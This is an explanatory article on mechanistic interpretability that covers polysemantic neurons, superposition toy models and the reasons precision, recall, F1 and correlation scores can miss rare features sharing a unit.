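# Polysemantic units that follow a local rule on common inputs and encode unrelated features on rare ones

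## Units, local rules and the exceptions a rule can miss

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as text or a photograph, into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Training sets the weights, the numbers each layer uses to compute its activations, and nobody decides in advance what any single activation should represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the activations and weights of trained networks. Researchers often start by picking one activation, looking at the inputs that make it large, and stating a simple rule that fits them. The rule can pass almost every check but fail on rare inputs that the checks miss, because the same activation also responds to something unrelated.

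A unit is one coordinate of a layer's activations. In a language model it is usually a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. With the common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the activation is

a = ReLU(w · h + b),

where h is the list of numbers coming in, w the neuron's weights and b its bias. When a is well above zero, researchers say that the unit fires. In a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position of an image, a unit is a channel, meaning one such computation repeated across the picture. There is a reason to study single coordinates at all. As Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, explain, the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, so a neuron is more likely to mean something by itself than an arbitrary mixture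 of neurons is.

A window is the short stretch of input that a rule uses. For text it might be the last two tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model reads), and for an image a small patch. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) follows a typical convention and counts an n-gram, a run of n tokens, as triggering a neuron if the neuron's activation is not zero at the last of those tokens. This convention attributes every activation to the window, even when something earlier in the text caused it.

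A local rule predicts a unit's activation from the window alone. Its prediction, r(window), may be a plain yes or no or an expected strength. The unit's actual activation on the whole input x is a(x), and an exception is an input on which a(x) clearly differs from r(window).

One text rule is "fires on the second token of 'social security'". Here r is 1 if the last two tokens are "social" and "security", and 0 otherwise. Such a unit can be useful to a model because the phrase means something that neither word means alone. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons in the Pythia language models for 21 compound terms, and found many that almost perfectly distinguished the full phrase from phrases with only one of its words.

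For images, a well-studied rule is "fires on a curve of a given orientation". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to one orientation. As the curve rotates away from that orientation, the unit's activation falls and the next unit in the family begins to fire. A rule for one of these units therefore predicts how strongly it fires at each orientation.

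### Features, polysemantic units and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Gurnee and colleagues use the term for properties that most people would recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that networks may also work with concepts that have no natural human description. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction, a fixed pattern across all the units of a layer. When the feature is present, the layer's activations contain that pattern, scaled by the feature's strength.

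A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues give the example of an InceptionV1 unit labelled 4e:55, which fires for cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. They considered whether some subtle property might unite these, but images optimised to excite the unit contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common element. Barez and colleagues define the word more strictly, requiring that changing the unit's activation also affect the model's behaviour in connection with both concepts. Under the looser and more common definition, the unit only has to respond to the features.

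The leading explanation of such units is superposition, in which a layer uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. In a layer with two units, for example, feature A, the phrase "social security", might add (1, 0) to the activations, while an unrelated feature B adds (0.6, 0.8). The first unit's activation is then 1 when only A is present and 0.6 when only B is. If that unit is used to measure A, B contributes a false 0.6, which is called interference. Its size is the inner product of the two directions, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

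With two features, the layer could avoid the problem by giving B the direction (0, 1), but no arrangement avoids it with three, because a plane has room for only two directions at right angles. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add to the definition the condition that some decoder must be able to recover each feature to within a stated error. This excludes directions that overlap so much that the features are lost. Toy models, which are small networks trained on invented features, show when training produces overlapping directions that still meet this condition.

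Polysemanticity describes what a unit responds to, and superposition is one explanation for it. Shi and colleagues give a simple case of polysemanticity without superposition. Two features, A and B, start on separate axes, one per unit, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to both features (one of them rises with A and falls with B), so both units are polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers each one in full. Polysemantic units also appear in models that have spare capacity. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of the competing explanations for polysemanticity contributes in a trained network. An unrelated exception to a unit's local rule is therefore direct evidence of polysemanticity but only indirect evidence of superposition.

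### Four ways a rule can fail

An exception alone reveals little about what is wrong with the rule. There are at least four possibilities, and they require different repairs.

The rule may describe only part of the category that the unit responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to fire on the names of athletes in a particular sport. When they averaged the activations for every token in the vocabulary, most of these neurons turned out to respond to the sport in general, including its players. In such cases, a broader rule covers the exceptions.

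A rule can also be too broad and predict activations that don't occur. In the largest Pythia model they studied, the same researchers found a neuron that fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied such exceptions systematically in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. For features in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, they extracted explicit rules of the form "a Canadian city, then later the word 'speaks', promotes 'English'". Many of these rules have a counterpart that suppresses the feature. In their illustration, the expected response does not appear if the city is Montreal. Inspecting the inputs that activate a feature most strongly will seldom reveal these exceptions, because the feature is inactive on them.

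A local rule sometimes fails because its window is too short. One neuron in a Pythia model fires on the word "return" only when the surrounding text is Go code. Two inputs can end in the same token and produce different activations, so no function of that token alone can predict the neuron's activation correctly. The rule needs a longer window or an added condition on the context.

Finally, the unit may follow the rule and also encode an unrelated feature. Widening or narrowing the rule doesn't help, because no single category covers both. An accurate description has to list them: the second token of "social security", or the unrelated feature. The "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found are like this, and some of the unrelated inputs activate them more strongly than the phrase does. Such failures are hard to catch because the rule is correct on the inputs that suggested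 it, so researchers have no reason to revise it in ways that might uncover the other inputs.

A neuron can appear to encode unrelated features when its rule has been described too narrowly. For example, a neuron might fire for both a bank that lends money and the bank of a river. Standard measures count this as two concepts sharing a neuron. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested that interpretation on nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning with pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. The shared word consistently produced more overlap in neuron activations. Many of these neurons seem to respond to the word form before the model has determined which sense is meant. For such a neuron, "fires on the word 'bank'" would be a complete rule, and "fires on lenders" would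 be too narrow. Among the input pairs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent shared a word form. Ait Hou and Hwa chose their sentences for ambiguous words, so this figure doesn't estimate the general rate, but it is a good reason to look for one simple description before calling two responses unrelated.

A unit can also be wrongly called polysemantic. If networks use concepts that people have no words for, two responses that look unrelated may have something in common. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the distinction between monosemantic and polysemantic units depends on what one counts as a single feature. It seems safe to count cat faces and car fronts as separate features, but many text units will require judgement.

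### Why a local unit can still break a local rule

A simple rule can miss exceptions even when a unit is computed strictly from the window. In the Pythia models, the activation of a first-layer neuron depends only on the current token, so the window is one token long and a table with one entry for every token in the vocabulary is a perfect rule. But a short rule such as "fires on the names of months" is a guess about that table, and it may be wrong at any entry nobody has checked.

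Someone could check every one-token window in 50,000 runs if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are 2.5 billion two-token windows, 125 trillion three-token windows, and far more possible image patches. Locality limits where the cause of an exception can lie, which rules out cases like the Go neuron, but the rule could still give the wrong value on some windows.

Locality may make it easier for features to share a unit. Gurnee and colleagues point out that exactly one n-gram of a given length ends at each position in a text. Two different two-token phrases can therefore never end at the same position, so a unit that responds to both never has to represent both at once. Other units can then help identify which phrase was present. When Gurnee and colleagues added the activations of three neurons that all fire on "social security" but otherwise respond to different things, the sum separated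 the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed.

### Agreement in behaviour and agreement in mechanism

A rule agrees with a unit in behaviour if r(window) is close to a(x) on every input in some tested set. It agrees in mechanism if the network reaches a(x) by computing what the rule describes. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for explanations of whole models. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if the outputs match, and explanatory faithfulness if the internal steps match as well. Explanatory faithfulness comes from *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold that matching outputs are not sufficient if the algorithms behind them differ. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026)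 quotes an older example from the philosopher Carl Craver, multiplication with two sticks marked in logarithmic scales. The sticks give the right products, but most people do not multiply that way.

Polysemantic units complicate this contrast, because the network may well compute the rule. Suppose the activation is

a = ReLU(u + v + b),

where u is the contribution from the feature in the rule and v the contribution from an unrelated one. Whenever the unrelated feature is absent, v is zero and the unit behaves exactly as the rule predicts, for exactly the reason the rule gives. A claim about mechanism thus has two parts: that the unit computes the rule, and that nothing else can make it fire. Evidence for the first may be excellent while the second stays open.

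Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the units they call curve detectors do detect curves. They optimised images to excite the units, examined natural images, drew artificial curves and rotated real ones. They also found a curve-detecting algorithm in the incoming weights, checked that later units use the output as expected, and set weights by hand that largely reproduced the behaviour. Even so, they wrote that the arguments "don't fully exclude the possibility of some rare secondary case", and they noted many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

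Comparing internal steps does not automatically reveal the exceptions a rule misses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness relative to a distribution of inputs. If the unrelated feature never occurs in that distribution, v stays at zero, and the internal steps match as closely as the outputs do.

Whether these exceptions matter depends on what the rule is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can only be interpreted at some chosen level of precision, and that a rough account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees about its behaviour require a much more precise one. A rule that ignores the exceptions will do well on average if they are rare and harmless and new inputs resemble the tested ones.

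New inputs often do not resemble the tested ones. A feature that almost never appears in English news may appear on every page of German text or source code, and an exception that was negligible in the check becomes the unit's ordinary behaviour. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found a similar problem in whole models. It compared networks with simplified versions of themselves, which behaved alike on familiar kinds of data but differently on unfamiliar ones, including programming languages absent from training. The cause there was the simplification rather than a second feature in one unit, but someone who relies on either a simplified model or a local rule can be misled by tests on familiar data.

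Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. The same holds for a unit's responses. A thousand matching inputs can establish that a unit fires on "social security", but they provide no evidence about how it responds to a feature that none of them contained. If the unit also fires on such a feature, anyone who uses it to detect the phrase will get false alarms where that feature appears, and anyone who switches it off to remove one response may unknowingly remove the other.

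## Toy models: why a common and a rare feature share one unit

When one unit responds both to "social security" and to something unrelated, it can send later layers a false signal. Training penalises the resulting errors, so sharing the unit must either reduce the loss in some other way or be an accident that training never corrected. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) examines this trade-off in networks small enough to inspect completely, using invented features whose frequency and importance the researchers set.

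### Storing more features than dimensions

The input to their model is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is usually absent, which makes its number x_i zero. When it is present, its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction W_i of feature i. To read the feature back, the network takes the inner product of h with that same direction, adds a bias b_i and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average over inputs of

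Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The importance I_i is the weight of each error on feature i in the loss. Frequency is a separate quantity, the probability p_i that the feature is present.

A network with five features and two hidden dimensions stored more features as they became rarer. When the features were almost always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

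The ReLU matters because it treats positive and negative interference differently. If only feature i is present, at full strength, the readout of another feature j is ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j). With a bias of zero, a negative inner product gives exactly zero, which is correct. A linear readout keeps the negative number as an error, so the loss grows with the square of the inner product whatever its sign. A slightly negative bias also lets the ReLU remove small positive interference, but it weakens the true signal. An input optimised to add up many small overlaps can still overcome this bias.

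### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example has a common feature A, a rare feature B and one hidden unit h that encodes both. Suppose the features are present independently with probabilities p_A and p_B, and let x_A and x_B be 1 when the corresponding feature is present and 0 when it is absent. If the network gives the features opposite signs, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0, then h = x_A − x_B.

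| Features present | h | Readout of A | Readout of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both readouts are correct except when A and B occur together and cancel. That happens with probability p_A p_B, so the expected loss from sharing is

(I_A + I_B) p_A p_B.

The network could instead reserve the dimension for A and drop B. It would then make an error every time B occurred, with an expected loss of

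I_B p_B.

Sharing is better whenever p_A is less than I_B / (I_A + I_B). If the two features are equally important, the threshold is one half, the same value Shi and colleagues derive for two equally frequent features. When strengths vary between 0 and 1, as in the original model, the constants change but the loss from sharing is still proportional to p_A p_B.

The threshold does not depend on how often B occurs, because both losses are proportional to B's frequency. However rare B is, storing it opposite A gives a lower loss than dropping it, provided that A is not too common. Suppose A is present in one input in ten, B in one in ten thousand, and both have importance 1. Dropping B gives an average loss of 0.0001, and sharing gives 0.00002. Sharing barely affects A, whose readout is wrong in only one in ten thousand of its occurrences, while B is lost in one in ten of its own.

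If B is unimportant rather than rare, so that an error on B counts a hundredth as much as an error on A, sharing the dimension lowers the loss only when A is present in less than about 1 percent of inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and relative importance. The solutions switched abruptly between dropping a feature and sharing the dimension, broadly as their calculated losses predicted.

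By the same formula, expected loss is lower when each pair combines a common feature with a rare one. Consider two common features with probability p and two rare ones with probability q, all equally important, and two dimensions that can each hold one opposite pair. Pairing each common feature with a rare one gives an expected loss of 4pq. Pairing the common features with each other and the rare ones with each other gives 2p² + 2q², which is larger by 2(p − q)². Training may not find the better arrangement, however. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, had trouble moving from one geometric arrangement to another.

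### When a rare feature gets no direction

In m dimensions, at most 2m directions, arranged as m opposite pairs, can all have inner products of zero or less with one another. Any further feature must interfere positively with some of the others, which causes error even when one of them occurs alone, not only when they occur together.

The pentagon shows the effect because it holds five features in a space with room for only two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues varied how often one of the five features appeared and kept each of the others present in 5 percent of inputs. As that feature became rarer, the directions of the other four moved towards it and left it less room. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

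*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) found the same tendency in much larger versions of the model, with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them present at a time. In narrow networks, some features had directions of nearly zero length, even when all features were equally frequent. Above a critical width, every feature received a direction. This width grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number of features present. When some features were more frequent than others, the frequent ones took up more space and were more likely to receive a direction. According to the paper, features receive directions in order of frequency as the width grows, with the rarest last.

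A layer can therefore encode a rare feature with little added loss only while it has room for it. If real networks behave like these models, common features should share units with moderately rare features in a narrow layer and with rarer ones in a wider layer. The exceptions to a local rule could then become rarer, and harder to find, as models grow.

Another toy model gives a similar division under a different objective. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), features share a dimension only when giving slightly more of it to any of them would reduce the loss by the same amount. Very important features get their own dimensions, unimportant ones get none, and those in between can share. Shi and colleagues explain that this sharing occurs only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare large values, exceeds 3. For a feature that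 is simply present or absent, this happens when its probability of being present is below about 21 percent. So rarity makes sharing possible in this model too, but whether a rare feature is stored depends on its importance.

### What changes when the shared coordinate is a neuron

This does not yet explain why a particular unit responds to two features, because the hidden layer in the basic model has no preferred axes. Applying the same orthogonal matrix O to every feature direction leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, since (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀW. In a layer of two or more dimensions, an opposite pair can therefore lie along one coordinate or across several, so which features share the first coordinate depends on an arbitrary choice of basis.

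A nonlinearity applied to each coordinate removes this freedom and also rules out the opposite-sign solution within a single unit. A ReLU neuron cannot have a negative activation, so if A has a positive weight into the neuron and B a negative one, B alone produces zero, the same output as when neither feature is present. Each feature can activate the neuron on its own only if both have positive weights, but then an activation of 1 could mean either A or B at full strength.

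Other units have to supply the missing information. In the example from the previous section, "social security" has the direction (1, 0) and an unrelated feature has (0.6, 0.8). The first unit responds to both, but subtracting three quarters of the second unit's activation from the first's gives 1 for the phrase and 0 for the other feature. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each respond to one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Separate units that respond to the kind of text would be enough to tell which of the two features was present.

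To test whether training produces such codes, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained models with ten features and five hidden neurons. They trained 1,000 networks at each setting and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron represented a single feature. Polysemantic neurons appeared as the features became rarer, and at frequencies of 4 percent or less each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so every feature can have its own pair, with each neuron belonging to four pairs and helping to represent four features.

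In that network the hidden ReLU does nothing useful, because the task is only to copy the input. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to output the absolute value of each feature, which it can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network had 100 features and 40 neurons. When features were fairly frequent, most neurons represented one feature each. When the feature frequency fell to about 3 percent, a few neurons were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance. At 0.1 percent, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

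Many of the neurons in between had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. The primary feature causes almost all of such a neuron's strongest activations, and the secondary features cause weaker ones, so anyone who inspects only the strongest activations will miss the secondary features. Elhage and colleagues saw a suggestive similarity to neurons in language models, but activation strength is an unreliable guide in those models, as the "social security" neurons show.

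Toy Models of Superposition also describes a way for two features to share a neuron so that one receives much less interference than the other. Suppose feature A has an incoming weight of magnitude 2 and an outgoing weight of 1/2, while feature B has an incoming weight of magnitude 1/2 and an outgoing weight of 2. Each feature reaches its own output at strength 1, but B adds only 1/4 to A's output, while A adds 4 to B's. Another neuron then suppresses B's output when A is present. This arrangement would suit a common A and a rare B, although the features in the experiment differed in importance rather than frequency.

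Whether features share neurons can depend on the training loss. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. Under the usual squared error, the network handled only half the features. Under a fourth-power error, which penalises a few large mistakes more heavily than many small ones, it handled all of them, using 5 to 7 neurons per feature, with each neuron shared by 10 to 12 features. The calculation for two features shows that sharing can lower the loss of a storage layer, but neurons that compute something new may not share under the same loss.

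### Features that never occur together

If the features aren't independent, the probability that both occur replaces the product p_A p_B. Features that exclude each other never occur together, so sharing a unit causes no error from both occurring at once. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks placed such features in opposite directions. The networks placed features that often occurred together at right angles when there were enough dimensions.

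Training can also favour overlap between features that often occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on lists recording which of 10,000 words occur in passages of text. When the hidden layer was narrow, or when training penalised large weights, words that occur together received overlapping directions. "December" then contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas", so the interference helped. A broader rule may be enough to describe a unit that responds to both words for this reason. The argument from rare co-occurrence applies better to unrelated features.

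Phrases of a fixed length exclude each other completely, since exactly one ends at each token. Gurnee and colleagues show why this matters by distinguishing two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, only one feature is present, and the network must not register it as the other. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the network must detect both without overestimating the strength of either.

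Alternating interference is fairly easy to filter with a threshold because the false signal is weaker than the true one. Simultaneous interference is harder to filter because the readout must produce the same output for medium and high activations but a different output for low ones. For two independent features that each occur with probability p, the benefit of storing a feature and the frequency of alternating interference are both proportional to p, while the frequency of simultaneous interference is proportional to p². Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether features share a unit. Simultaneous interference never occurs between two-token phrases.

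Phrases have two more properties that make them easy to store this way. A phrase is either present or absent, so a weak activation cannot mean that "social security" is faintly present. Phrases are also easy to detect, because a neuron needs only evidence that the previous token was "social" and the current one is "security" to clearly separate the phrase from near misses. Detecting that a text is in French, by contrast, may require adding up many small clues. Neuron 70M.L1.N111 in the smallest Pythia model fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which can never end at the same token.

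Phrases are mutually exclusive only with other phrases of the same length. A two-token phrase can end at the same token as a three-token one, and it can occur in a German text or a legal document. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues expect that an important, common feature will usually have some rare features that seldom occur with it and may share its neuron. They add that these rare features may be particularly hard to detect.

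### Large weights and negative biases

Exclusive features allow extreme compression in principle. Gurnee and colleagues give an idealised construction that stores any number n of them in two dimensions, by spacing their directions evenly around a circle of radius r. The inner product of two neighbouring directions is r² cos(2π/n). The readout must give 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for its neighbours, so

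r² + b = 1

r² cos(2π/n) + b = 0

Subtracting the equations gives r² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)), and the bias is b = −r² cos(2π/n). As n grows, neighbouring directions become nearly parallel, so the network needs long weight vectors to magnify the difference between them and a large negative bias to cancel what they have in common. The radius rises from about 1.2 for five features to about 22.5 for a hundred, while the bias goes from about −0.45 to about −506.

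The construction works only because no two features occur together. If two neighbouring features out of the hundred did, the readout for each would be about 507 instead of 1.

To look for a sign of this in trained models, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias, in every layer of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (The formula in their appendix for this product is actually the formula for the bias alone, but both become steadily more negative as n grows.) Early layers stood out for combining large weights with negative biases. Based on this and the toy models, they suggested that roughly the first quarter of the neuron layers use much more superposition than the rest.

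The measurement is consistent with the explanation but doesn't rule out others. The construction has a separate readout for every feature, so it describes how a layer's input can hold many features, not how one neuron comes to represent several. Gurnee and colleagues expect the same combination of weights and biases to limit interference in that case too. But they acknowledge that something other than superposition could produce the pattern, so a large negative bias doesn't prove that a particular neuron has a second feature. They add that features less exclusive than phrases might share neurons without producing this pattern.

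### Explanations that need no shortage of dimensions

Units can also become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks that have at least as many units as features. The weights start out random, so each feature happens to be more strongly connected to one unit than to any other. If training rewards sparse activations, that connection's advantage grows until only that unit represents the feature. Two unrelated features may start out most strongly connected to the same unit and end up sharing it, which is called incidental polysemanticity.

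The expected number of these collisions is easy to calculate. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, and each pair has a chance of 1/m of starting with the same one of m units, so the average is

n(n − 1) / 2m.

With 256 features and 256 units, this gives about 128 colliding pairs. With 4,096 units, sixteen times the number of features, it still gives about 8. For 10,000 features, the layer would need about 50 million units to bring the average down to one pair. In a model with the same tied readout that Elhage and colleagues use, training separates two colliding features if they enter the unit with the same sign. If their signs are opposite, the ReLU hides the interference and the pair stays together, so about half the pairs remain.

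The count assumes that the two features almost never occur together, because errors on inputs containing both would push them apart during training. The product p_A p_B therefore matters here as well. If B is rare, such inputs are so infrequent that training exerts little pressure to undo an accidental overlap with A. This can explain why sharing persists even in a layer where it brought no advantage.

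Another possibility is the rotation of orthogonal features, described in the previous section. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that this can happen even in a layer of neurons, where the nonlinearity favours alignment with the axes. Gurnee and colleagues tested for it in early layers of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They compared how well individual neurons and random mixtures of neurons identified compound words. If the features lay in arbitrary directions, individual neurons should do no better than the mixtures, but the best neurons did clearly better.

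This is evidence against an arbitrary rotation of the whole layer, though features could still be rotated within small groups of neurons. The test also doesn't show that there are more features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues base that claim on the number of things a language model appears to recognise. They think GPT-3, which was released in 2020 and has about 5 million neurons, can probably recognise more people's names than it has neurons. This is plausible for a whole model, but it isn't a count of the features in any one layer. Shi and colleagues say that demonstrating the claim would require recovering more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions.

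*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* mentions another cause, redundancy, in which training spreads one feature over several neurons. Several of these causes could operate in the same layer. As of September 2026, when Shi and colleagues published their survey, no one had measured how much each contributes in trained models.

In a toy model, widening the layer would help to distinguish these three causes. Superposition for lack of space should disappear once there is a dimension for every feature, incidental collisions should decline only in proportion to 1/m, and rotation should not depend on width at all. But a real network has no fixed list of features. If it behaves like Guo and colleagues' models, a wider layer will also encode rarer features that the narrower one dropped, and a unit that stops encoding one unrelated feature may start encoding another.

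## Agreement scores: what they miss when a feature is rare

Researchers usually check a rule by computing an agreement score, which measures how well the rule's predictions match the unit's activations on a set of inputs. Because an unrelated feature is rare, it can share the unit with little interference, but it also hardly affects the score. It may lower the score by less than a thousandth, or not at all if it never occurs in the set.

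### Precision, recall, F1 and correlation

The simplest scores treat firing as a yes-or-no matter. A window counts as a hit if the rule predicts firing and the unit fires. It is a false prediction if the rule predicts firing but the unit stays silent, and a missed firing if the unit fires although the rule predicts silence. The remaining windows are correct silences, usually by far the largest group. With H hits, F false predictions and M missed firings,

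precision = H / (H + F)

recall = H / (H + M)

F1 = 2H / (2H + F + M)

Precision is the share of predicted firings that occur, and recall is the share of actual firings that the rule predicts. F1 is their harmonic mean and is close to 1 only when both are. If a unit also responds to an unrelated feature, the rule doesn't predict the firings that feature causes, so recall falls while precision stays the same.

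Researchers disagree about which quantity to call precision. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, use the definitions above, which treat the rule as a prediction about the unit. Gurnee and colleagues treat the unit as a detector of the feature, so their precision is the share of the unit's firings on which the feature is present. Huang and colleagues call that recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe the choice as arbitrary and follow Huang and colleagues. Later that year, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) used the opposite definitions in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. F1 is the same under both conventions because it is symmetric in F and M.

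Accuracy is the share of all windows on which the rule and the unit agree, including those where the rule correctly predicts that the unit won't fire. This makes it nearly useless for a unit that seldom fires. If a unit fires on one window in 1,000, a rule that predicts it never fires is 99.9 percent accurate.

Correlation takes the strength of each activation into account:

correlation = mean of (a − ā)(r − r̄) / (s_a s_r)

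Here a is the unit's activation and r is the strength the rule predicts. Over the test, their averages are ā and r̄ and their standard deviations are s_a and s_r. The correlation is 1 when activation plotted against prediction forms a rising straight line.

### A feature that occurs once in a million windows

Suppose that a unit fires with strength 1 on a certain phrase, which occurs in 1 of every 1,000 windows. The unit also fires on an unrelated feature, which occurs in 1 of every 1,000,000. The rule predicts 1 on the phrase and 0 everywhere else. A test of n randomly chosen windows contains no exception with probability

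(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

If a feature appears on average in one window per million, a random test of 100,000 windows has about a 90 percent chance of containing no examples of it, and a test of a million has about a 37 percent chance. Whenever a test contains no examples, every agreement score is perfect.

Most scores barely change even when the test contains an exception. A typical sample of a million windows contains the phrase 1,000 times. The table shows the scores if the unrelated feature occurs once in that sample and makes the unit fire either as strongly as the phrase does or ten times as strongly.

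| Score | No exception | One exception, strength 1 | One exception, strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.953 |
| Squared error, as a share of total squared activation | 0 | 0.1% | 9.1% |

One unpredicted activation lowers F1 by one part in 2,000, however strong it is. Squared error does depend on strength, so an unpredicted activation of 10 adds 100 to the total, as much as 100 unpredicted activations of strength 1. The effect is larger in a small test. Among 100,000 windows with 100 occurrences of the phrase, one exception of strength 10 lowers the correlation to 0.71. If many tests of that size were run, about nine in ten would give a perfect correlation and the rest a poor one. A researcher could easily dismiss the poor results as outliers, although they are the only evidence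 of the second feature.

Squared error doesn't help detect weak exceptions. If the unrelated feature activates the unit at a tenth of the usual strength, the exception adds only 0.01 to the total error. A researcher who counts only activations above 0.5 as firing will miss it entirely.

### What a clean test can establish

A test without errors still limits how common exceptions can be. If exceptions occur at rate p, the probability of seeing none in n independent windows is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5 percent when

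p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If n windows contain no exceptions, the exception rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 100,000 windows, that limit is 3 in 100,000. If the phrase occurs only once in 1,000 windows, exceptions at that rate would make up about 3 percent of the unit's firings. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about 3 million windows with no exceptions.

Inspecting only the windows on which the unit fires saves labour. In the example, 1 firing in 1,001 is an exception, so about 3,000 inspected firings should be enough to find one. Collecting those firings still requires running the network on about 3 million windows.

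The bound assumes that the windows are independent and come from the distribution the researcher cares about, and both assumptions often fail in practice. Tokens from the same document are not independent. If the unrelated feature occurs only in German legal texts, a million tokens from 1,000 documents are closer to 1,000 samples than to a million. The bound also applies to only one rule. To be 95 percent confident that the bounds for 10,000 rules all hold at once, a researcher has to replace the 3 with about 12.

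### Thresholds that leave room for exceptions

*Neurons in Large Language Models* sets unusually explicit standards for a local rule. It searches OPT, Meta's family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, for neurons that detect particular tokens regardless of what comes before them. A neuron counts as a token detector if at most five tokens account for at least 95 percent of its activations, and if it fires at least 95 percent of the time each of those tokens is present. The test used more than 5 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit and program code. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, one of which fires on "weather" with or without a capital letter.

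With these thresholds, precision and recall are both at least 0.95, so up to 5 percent of a detector's firings may be unrelated to its tokens. If the tokens occur once in 1,000 windows, a neuron could also fire for an unrelated feature that occurs once in 19,000 windows and still qualify as a detector. That feature would be more than fifty times as common as the unrelated feature in the example above.

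The count also leaves out the start-of-text token, because it causes most of the activations of many neurons. This is reasonable in a study of words, but a neuron could fire mainly on that token, and otherwise on "weather", and still count as a detector of "weather". Researchers can easily exclude an anomaly they know about, but a rare one that nobody has noticed ends up in the remaining 5 percent.

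The same paper reports that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 percent of neurons never fired on a larger collection of over 20 million tokens. It calls these neurons "dead" but acknowledges that they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in that collection. By the 3/n bound, a neuron that doesn't fire in 20 million tokens could still fire as often as about once every 7 million tokens.

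### Tests made from the strongest activations

Many researchers start with the texts that activate a unit most, because randomly sampled windows would contain almost no activations of a unit that fires rarely. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, did this for every neuron in a six-layer language model. For each neuron, they took the 20 text excerpts with the highest activations, each 1,024 tokens long, and used a random half to build a rule and the other half to test it.

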